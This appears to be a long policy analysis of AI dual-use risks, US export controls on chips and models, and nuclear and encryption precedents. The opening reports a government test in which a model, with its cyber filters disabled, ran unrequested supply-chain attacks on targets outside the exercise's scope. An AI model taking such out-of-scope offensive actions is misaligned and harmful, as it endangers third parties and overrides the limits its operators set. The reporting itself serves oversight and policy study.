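The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated networks. The institute switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber requests. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (breaking into a supplier to reach its customers) in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for this attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the exercise. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

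This result depends on both whether the model can carry out the attack and whether it attempts it. A criminal would ask for the attack, so 29.2 percent may understate what Astra could do for one. But a simulation may be easier to attack than a real company's network. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that the skill is not limited to simulations.

More recent news about encryption is less alarming than it first seemed. On 30 November Anthropic published four mathematical papers based on results from an internal version of Claude. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist such attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. According to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise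 fears of cracking encryption*, a group of 21 leading cryptographers said the work "falls far short" of breaking the standards.

US agencies reached a similar view but still want organisations to replace older encryption faster. In a joint statement, they said recent AI discoveries affected some cryptography in use without posing "an immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, sounded more worried. Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption* quotes him as saying that his company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details. Outsiders cannot tell whether he knows of a worse result until those details are published. The published papers show that AI can find new attacks on encryption, but not that it can break the encryption people rely on.

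### Evidence on biological weapons

Only one randomised laboratory trial has tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of work needed to make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They then attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from genetic material.

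Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could easily have been due to chance.

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists, but too few people succeeded in either group to rule out a smaller effect. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, so that ten people in its group finished instead of five, the difference would not have passed the usual test of statistical significance. A fivefold increase, to about 25 people, would have been clear.

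The models have also improved a great deal since then. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best newer evidence comes from developers. In its June 2026 system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

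These findings are consistent with the trial because they concern different people. A beginner may fail because cells die or a pipette slips, which written advice does little to prevent. A trained team already has the lab skills but may be held back by a design problem that a model can solve. Policy that focuses only on novices could therefore miss the people whom AI helps most. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders would have more reason to trust its judgement if an independent group had run the tests.

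### Whether anyone can separate the harm from the benefit

Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity need almost the same skills, because both have to find flaws and confirm that they can be exploited. A model trained to be bad at finding flaws would also be bad at protecting a hospital's computer systems.

Trump's June order shows how closely AI's harmful and beneficial uses are linked. It singles out models for their hacking abilities, but it also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to those models where appropriate, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

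Anthropic's four papers on encryption illustrate the same point. Only one describes an attack, and the other three support the security of this kind of encryption. Mathematicians test an encryption method by trying to break it, so an AI that could never attack encryption could do little to help check it.

Beneficial and harmful uses are easier to separate in biology. A model can explain how antibodies work, or help a doctor read a scan, without giving detailed advice on making a virus spread more easily. Most users would never notice the missing advice. The separation is harder in vaccine research, because researchers sometimes need to know exactly how a dangerous virus behaves.

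The third step of the argument is therefore strongest for hacking, where the evidence of harmful ability is also strongest. This makes regulation difficult, because defenders most want to use the same models that most need control.

Even when a skill cannot be divided into harmless and harmful parts, developers can give defenders access first, so that hospitals and banks can repair flaws before criminals have an equally good model. Developers can also forbid particular projects. The Standard cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told his researchers to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". His instruction restricted what staff did with the models but left the models' mathematical ability intact.

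### The general-purpose objection

Critics say that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so the label "dual-use" is too broad to be useful. They are right about AI as a whole. A spam filter has little in common with a model that can hack into a bank, and a rule that treated them alike would waste officials' time and burden harmless businesses.

The objection is weaker against a definition based on specific dangerous abilities. Electricity is general-purpose too, but governments regulate high-voltage equipment. Biden's definition would have excluded the spam filter because it could not perform any of the dangerous tasks, and Trump's category is even narrower.

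Capability tests have problems too. A general model gains many skills at once, and its developer may not know which ones until after training. Officials also have to decide how much skill is too much. Under Trump's order, they use a classified benchmark, which makes it harder for criminals to learn what the government can detect but also harder for outside researchers to find mistakes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

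### How much danger a model adds

A restriction prevents harm only if it takes away something that people could not easily get elsewhere. This is why the biology trial compared AI with the internet rather than with no help at all. Biden's definition included a similar test, whether a model "substantially" lowered the barrier for non-experts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal group has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a hospital with ordinary hacking tools, 5 percent with an open-weight model, and 6 percent with a restricted frontier model. The frontier model triples the risk compared with ordinary tools, but keeping it from the group would lower the chance only from 6 to 5 percent, because the group could still use the open-weight model. If the frontier model raised the chance to 25 percent, the same restriction would prevent far more harm.

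The comparison can change within months. Once a developer releases an open-weight model as good as last year's restricted one, restricting the older model achieves little. But increases in danger that look small individually can add up. If ten successive models each add 2 percentage points to the chance of an attack, together they add 20. Officials should therefore also compare a new model with the tools people had several years ago.

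The tests of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show a large gain between two OpenAI models, but not how much either adds to what attackers already have. To find out, testers could give one group of skilled hackers the new model, give another the best free tools, and compare how often each group breaks in. The biology trial used this design with novices.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

Computing power is a poor measure of what a finished model can do, but it appealed to the drafters of Biden's order because it is easy to calculate before the model exists. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data.

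Training a hypothetical model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations. The model would meet the order's parameter test but use only 3 percent of the computing that would trigger a report. If its developers trained it on answers from a much stronger model, it could learn some dangerous skills while staying far below the reporting threshold.

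The threshold could also require a company to report a model that could not help anyone build a weapon, such as a weather-prediction model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The lower threshold for biological models was meant to account for specialised models, which can be dangerous at a much smaller size. But it treated a model that designs crop enzymes the same as one that redesigns viruses if both used the same amount of computing power. A computing threshold is better used to decide which models to test. Officials could then base any restriction on the results, and could also test smaller models when they had a specific reason for concern.

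### Two questions from arms control

If almost all technology is dual-use, officials need another way to decide what they can control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the difficulty of controlling a technology comes from what countries can learn about each other's use of it. The paper considers how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and the armed forces.

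Dual-use technologies are hardest to control when their military and civilian forms look alike and they are used throughout a country's economy and military. An inspector has to see enough to catch cheating without seeing too much else. If a weapon looks nothing like a civilian product, a satellite photograph may be enough. If the two look alike, the inspector has to go inside and examine how people use them. When the technology is also widely used, such an inspection can expose company secrets and military plans, so the country is likely to refuse.

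Vaynman and Volpe wrote about agreements between states, but a national regulator faces similar problems. The table applies their two questions to four kinds of AI.

| System | Can an outsider tell military use from civilian use? | How deeply is it embedded in civilian life? | What this means for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | An inspector can identify the chip but not what it is computing | Deeply, through data centres that serve many industries | Officials can track sales, but refusing a buyer also stops its civilian work |
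| General model | Rarely from the model; sometimes from records of its use | Very deeply | Limits on particular users and uses are more practical than a general ban |
| Biological design model | Sometimes, if an expert can see what the user is designing | Mainly in laboratories and drug companies | Checking users is feasible because there are fewer of them |
| Targeting system | Usually, from its links to weapons and military sensors | Hardly at all | Easy to define as military, but armed forces will resist inspection |

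Chips are easier to track than software because they are physical objects that come from a small number of factories. But a chip that trains a medical model can later train a military one, and an inspector would need to see the owner's data or software to tell the difference. Regulating chips is therefore a reasonable way to control who gets computing power, but it works poorly for controlling what people do with it.

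Military use of general AI models is hard to distinguish from civilian use and hard for outsiders to detect. The same model can write a school essay and help plan an air strike. When a model runs on its developer's servers, records of customers' requests can reveal some misuse. Outsiders have no access to such records once an army runs the model on its own classified network or the developer publishes the weights. An international agreement to ban military use of general models would therefore be very hard to verify.

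Biological design models are better candidates for control at source than general models, even though the evidence of harm is weaker. Far fewer people need them, and many users belong to institutions that already review dangerous experiments. A developer could check who is asking for the most sensitive tools without inconveniencing millions of customers. A mistaken restriction would do only modest damage, whereas one on a general model could affect a large part of the economy.

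Targeting systems are the easiest to classify but may be the hardest to inspect. Anyone who examined Maven closely, for example, could learn how US commanders work. A targeting system may also rely on a general model that its maker sells to ordinary businesses. A foreign army could then buy access to that model and build the rest itself, even if a government banned exports of the whole system.

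## Export controls and limits on access to models

US export law tightly controls advanced AI chips but has no standing rule aimed at AI models. The government published one in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it required a licence for two Anthropic models and dropped the requirement 18 days later. Developers therefore make most decisions about who can use a powerful model, but they lose that control if they publish its weights.

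### How US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on dual-use items. An exporter first looks for its product on a control list, where each entry has a number and a technical description. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The entry and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

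Even an unlisted product can need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. For example, the buyer may be on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that BIS considers a security risk, or the exporter may know that the buyer is building missiles. BIS can also inform a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence.

If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

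The law also covers many goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can need a US licence if the factory used US technology or equipment. The law does not cover published information, so nobody needs a licence to send a paper or program abroad if anyone can already download it.

### Chip rules from 2022 to 2025

The current chip controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, altered versions of its best chips that fell just outside the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the performance test to cover them. It also restricted exports to third countries if the chips were for an entity based in China.

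In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and two more foreign direct product rules. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights

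The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, would have extended chip licensing worldwide, with easier terms for 18 allies. It also created entry 4E091 for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

Under this entry, a developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, but only to require a report. According to LexBlog, BIS would have applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally have refused the licence.

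The law firm King & Spalding explains that the rule left out open-weight models of any size. It covered closed weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology, so a Dubai company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips could have needed US permission to send it to another country.

The exclusion for open weights followed the general rule on published information. A developer could have published its model's weights without a licence, but would have needed one to sell the same model privately to a customer in India. The exclusion made sense only if the best open models stayed well behind the best closed ones.

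The rule was also meant to stop foreign customers from training a model on rented US computers and then moving the weights abroad. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned cloud providers that they could be liable for helping a customer outside the allied group do this without a licence.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the announcement left companies unsure for 18 months which parts of the rule still applied. BIS did not formally remove the entry for weights until November 2026. A developer can probably now send closed weights to most foreign customers without a licence, unless the buyer or the intended use is restricted.

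### Renting chips in other countries

For years Chinese companies could not buy the best US chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in any of these places.

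The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit operations, the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, the combined speed of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number of chips, citing TechCrunch.

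At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take 10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) = 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or just over four years, to perform the 10^26 operations in the old weights rule. The limit is therefore far below what a company needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

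The rule can apply to chips that never move. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that were already doing this have until mid-February 2027 to get one. If a centre will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but not models that generate anything new.

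Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is a US company or its subsidiary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need one, except those between approved parties.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such rentals but that Congress has not passed. BIS now claims that the words "for an entity" have covered some of these deals since 2023, and it tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. A data centre operator that followed the earlier advice could fairly complain that it had no warning.

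The rule applies only to an export or a transfer abroad, so it also does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

### The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

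The dispute was about how much danger Fable 5 added. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the order followed work by Amazon researchers, who had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyber attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could also find them. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

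BIS withdrew the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. The government thus used an export order to obtain safety commitments that no statute required. It could do the same to another developer, so its power over models is greater than the control list suggests.

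| Layer | Main US export control in early December 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences based on destination, buyer and use, including for many foreign-made chips | Smuggling and buyers who hide their real customers |
| Data centres | A licence when a foreign centre rents Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing | Smaller rentals and, apparently, rentals inside the United States |
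| Model weights | No entry of their own; limits on certain buyers and uses; individual letters | Most private sales of closed weights, and all published weights |
| Models served to customers | Usually none on access itself, unless BIS sends a letter or the chip rental rule applies | Customers who copy a model through its answers |
| Applications | Only those that fit another entry, such as some military software | Most commercial products |

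### Four acts by one laboratory

A laboratory in California needs a licence to ship a server with eight H200 chips to a Malaysian company. It does not need one to ship the server to its own data centre in Malaysia, because the owner is American, but the supplier must send BIS monthly reports. Shipping the server to Japan would not in itself require a licence, but the laboratory would still have to consider whether Chinese companies will rent it.

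The laboratory also hires a Chinese engineer who lives in California on a work visa. She can normally work with the model's weights, because they are no longer on the control list. If her job involves listed technology, such as certain methods of making chips, the laboratory must check whether the deemed export rule requires a licence. A letter like the one Anthropic received would immediately end her access to the model.

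Next, a Chinese retailer pays to use the model through an online interface. The retailer receives answers, not weights, so the laboratory probably does not need a licence if it serves the model from California and the retailer is not on a restricted list. That could change if the laboratory serves the retailer from rented computers in Malaysia. Holland & Knight point out that BIS counts computing power used to provide models to a Chinese company, so the data centre may need a licence once the total passes the limit.

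Finally, the laboratory posts the weights online for anyone to download. Published technology falls outside the export rules, so the laboratory needs no licence, even though the Chinese retailer and everyone else can now get a copy. Publication is therefore the act that the law restricts least, although it gives away the most. The outcome is less clear if BIS has already sent the laboratory a letter about the model.

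### Chip sales to China and the Megaspeed case

The Trump administration has allowed some chip sales to China that earlier rules would have blocked. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remain off limits.

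By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, they would have given the company about 200 times the computing power that a Chinese company can rent abroad before the data centre needs a licence. At full theoretical speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days.

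Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling, then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. The *New York Times* reported that they did so after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, while the department says it followed proper procedure. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in the region to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

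The case became a political scandal after the *Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang told Congress in writing that he never believed this and that Nvidia had obeyed the law. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

Congressional leaders have since agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence package. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last committee chairman had given his approval. The package was not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

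- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Eastland gives a minimum of 18 months for the sales ban, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would make it permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the owner's inventory.
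- The Match Act would press allies to restrict chip-making equipment and then extend US controls to their companies. Firms such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China.

Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly unworkable. But the week of the hearings, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software, which makes that objection harder to defend.

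### EU and Chinese controls

The EU's export list has no entry for AI, but it covers some of the chips and equipment that AI depends on. Like US law, it leaves out technology that is already public. The EU has no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so a company in Munich can usually share controlled technology with a foreign employee in its own office. The Netherlands has gone further than the EU list by restricting exports of some ASML machines.

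Since 2020, China has required government approval to export certain AI techniques, including recommendation algorithms and speech synthesis. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok that included its algorithm. But China has generally let its companies publish model weights, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### Limits that developers set

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. In June it released the next model in two forms. Fable 5 had safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, was available to a smaller group.

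OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra in September, giving only a small group of testers the full cyber functions.

A developer that offers two versions has to make sure the public cannot unlock the dangerous one. Anthropic says it and outside testers, including the US and British governments, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. But Anthropic says no developer can currently make a model fully resistant, so it keeps customer data for 30 days to help it find and stop misuse.

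A developer that restricts access to a model also has to know who its approved customers are, because a criminal may steal a hospital's password or set up a fake security firm to get access. The law now requires chip exporters to ask foreign data centres about their customers, but export law usually doesn't require the same of a developer that serves a model from the United States, so the developer chooses its own checks.

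A customer who seems legitimate may be copying the model through distillation, which doesn't require access to its weights. No single question reveals the copying, and a large operation can spread its questions over many accounts. The White House science office's April 2026 memorandum made this a national security concern, but a memorandum cannot make copying a crime or create a licence requirement. Restricted release offers better protection because a few hundred known customers are easier to monitor than millions of strangers.

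### Whether the controls work

The evidence of evasion is strong, but there is no reliable public count of the chips involved. Huang's testimony confirms that some reached China. Renting chips made smuggling less necessary. Shenzhen University, for example, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The growth of data centres in South-East Asia suggests that the rental trade was large, though many of the chips in them also served other customers.

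The controls have not kept China far behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of those open models are Chinese, so the best Chinese models are probably not much more than four months behind.

The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies. Without them, the gap between US and Chinese models might have been two months, or Chinese companies might have been ahead. Some of their progress may also have come from copying US models, which chip controls cannot prevent. A company whose model matches a US model on a test may still lack the chips to run it for as many customers, or to run as many copies for a military.

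The controls have probably slowed China somewhat, but the public evidence cannot show by how much. The November rule should make their effect easier to see. If Chinese developers fall further behind after losing large chip rentals abroad, those rentals probably mattered a great deal.

### The cases for tighter and looser control

Supporters of tighter control argue that computing power is the part of AI that a government can most easily deny to a rival, since a state that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model at scale. They also want Congress to write the limits into law, so that a president cannot trade them away for revenue or a diplomatic deal. The 880,000 approved chips support their case, because one agency was approving sales to China while others were trying to limit what China could rent.

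Huang's main argument for looser controls is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market where it can grow and improve its chips. This is plausible over a decade, but a weaker reason to sell China the best chips now, because China has its own reasons to support Huawei whatever Washington does.

Strict controls can also drive away customers in friendly countries. When Anthropic shut off its models in June, companies outside the United States learned that a US order could cut off their access to a product overnight. A company that downloads an open-weight model, possibly a Chinese one, does not face that risk. Frequent shutoff orders could therefore increase demand for models that nobody can control.

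People who support chip controls to slow China also have reason to worry about US open-weight models, because publishing one gives Chinese companies the results of computing power that the controls are meant to deny them. To ban publication, the government would have to end the exclusion for published information in its export rules, and it would probably face the same free speech objections it faced over encryption. A US ban also would not stop Chinese companies from publishing their own models.

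Supporters of looser control want US companies to publish more models, so that developers around the world build on American ones. But a company cannot recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it. Chip controls do little to limit the damage, because a criminal group may need only one server to run the model.

The better approach is to leave most open-weight models alone and test the most capable ones before release. If a model adds a lot to what attackers can already do, the developer should delay publication while defenders prepare. Epoch's estimate suggests that someone else might publish an equally good model after only about four months. That could be long enough to repair the worst flaws in widely used software, but it is too short to prepare hospitals and vaccine makers for a new biological threat.

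## How nuclear energy, cryptography and biology were controlled

Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely because a bomb needs a rare material that inspectors can weigh. The US controlled encryption for years but eventually loosened the rules, because anyone with a computer could copy the code. In biology, the US government relies mostly on conditions attached to research grants, so it has little control over laboratories that don't need its money. AI chips have some of the features that made nuclear material controllable, while model weights are more like encryption code because they can be copied.

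Four features help show whether a precedent fits AI: whether the technology depends on a scarce physical input, how easily people can copy it, how much civilians gain from it, and whether outsiders can check that people obey the rules.

### The government monopoly on atomic energy

A year after Hiroshima, Congress put nuclear technology almost entirely under government control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A company could run a plant under contract but could not own it or the material inside.

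The Act also transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members. According to *Security Classification of Information*, Congress kept the wartime project's rigid controls on information and named the protected material Restricted Data in law. An official normally has to decide that a document is secret, but Restricted Data was secret automatically. A physicist who worked out a new weapon design at home could not lawfully publish it, even if no official had seen it. Congress also barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation, according to a copy of the law held by the NSA.

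The monopoly kept nuclear material under guard, but secrecy was much less effective. Soviet spies had already taken designs from the wartime project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The law also stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain, but Britain had helped build the American bomb and still tested its own in 1952.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind. This is a good reason not to postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will provide time for it.

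Congress rewrote the law in 1954. *Atomic Energy Acts* attributes the change to the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, which made extreme secrecy pointless. Power companies also wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower had proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries.

### Private reactors and the liability cap

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the U.S. Congress declared that atomic energy was "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". The Act let companies own reactors with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, and it owned the reactor fuel until 1964. Restricted Data remained secret automatically, though companies could apply for access to some of it.

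Companies were unwilling to build reactors even with a licence, because a serious accident could cost more than any insurer would cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. Private insurers covered the first $60 million and the government promised the other $500 million. Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's share through a common fund, and the limit is now about $16 billion.

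The liability cap helped start the industry, but it left the public exposed to losses above the limit. No US accident has led to losses near that limit. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million.

Some researchers want a similar arrangement for AI. Hatz describes work by Trout that examines the main features of nuclear law: the operator bears the liability, must carry insurance, and owes no more than a fixed amount. The insurance is worth copying because an insurer has a financial reason to check a developer's safety work. The cap is harder to justify, because power companies would not build reactors without one, but AI developers already build and sell frontier models, so a cap would subsidize what they are already doing.

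### The Baruch Plan and inspections that count material

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous stage of nuclear production, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first.

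The plan failed. Hatz cites Boudreaux's conclusion that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that secrecy, domestic politics and fears for national sovereignty weakened support too. The Chinese government would have the same suspicion about a US proposal to freeze AI development while American companies lead.

A less ambitious system worked better. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers committed themselves to pursue disarmament.

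Inspectors check these promises by keeping accounts of nuclear material. For each plant and period, they calculate:

missing material = starting stock + arrivals − departures − stock at the end.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 35. It should have 105 left. If inspectors find 104, one kilogram is missing. The IAEA's benchmark for the amount that could make a bomb is 8 kilograms, so this loss would be worrying but would not be enough for a bomb by itself.

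Accounts alone aren't enough at the largest plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten times the benchmark. So inspectors also use cameras and seals and visit the plants. The IAEA has no police force, but its board can refer a country that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Inspections, alliances and American pressure all helped persuade countries not to build bombs. The system also had serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and North Korea left the treaty before it tested a bomb in 2006. Vermeer also thinks that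 Eisenhower's programme to share civilian technology probably sped up the spread of weapons.

### How far chips and weights resemble nuclear material

| | Fissionable material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes; making it takes large, specialised plants | Yes; few factories can make them | Not in themselves, though training a large model takes many chips |
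| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy it | Very hard to copy without an advanced factory | Anyone with access can copy the file |
| Civilian value | High, but mainly in power stations, medicine and research | Very high, across many industries | Very high for general models |
| Checking compliance | Inspectors can measure amount and purity | Inspectors can count chips but cannot easily see what they compute | A copy leaves no gap in the owner's stock |

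Chips resemble fissionable material in some ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both are expensive, countable and dependent on a concentrated supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model with enriching uranium. In each case, a developer or government puts a controlled input through a long industrial process and can end up with something dangerous. But chips are the equipment used in the process, not the material it changes, as uranium is. Chips are also harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

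Chips are harder to control than nuclear material for two other reasons. Uranium for power stations usually contains 3 to 5 percent of the fissile isotope, and weapons uranium about 90 percent, so inspectors can learn something about the uranium's purpose by measuring its purity. They can't learn this by examining a chip. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability also falls as methods improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970. An agreement that limited chips would therefore need to tighten its limits regularly.

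The accounting method fails completely for weights, because copying them leaves nothing missing from the owner's stock.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that nuclear history has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights. A country that agreed to limit its chips could still download a model that another country had trained.

### The dispute over an IAEA for AI

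*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules, because both combine legal duties with inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) responds to the objection that an international AI agency could never start with enough power by pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors and grew over decades. The IAEA now has 178 member states. Its history shows that a weak agency can become stronger, though an AI agency may not have decades to do so.

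The main argument against the comparison, made in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is that inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material but have no equivalent way to measure what an AI system can do. Tests can miss skills that a developer adds later or that the tester does not know how to bring out. Hatz also lists Kaushik, and Klyman and Piliero, among the critics who object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Other critics say countries do not agree on AI's risks the way they agreed on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

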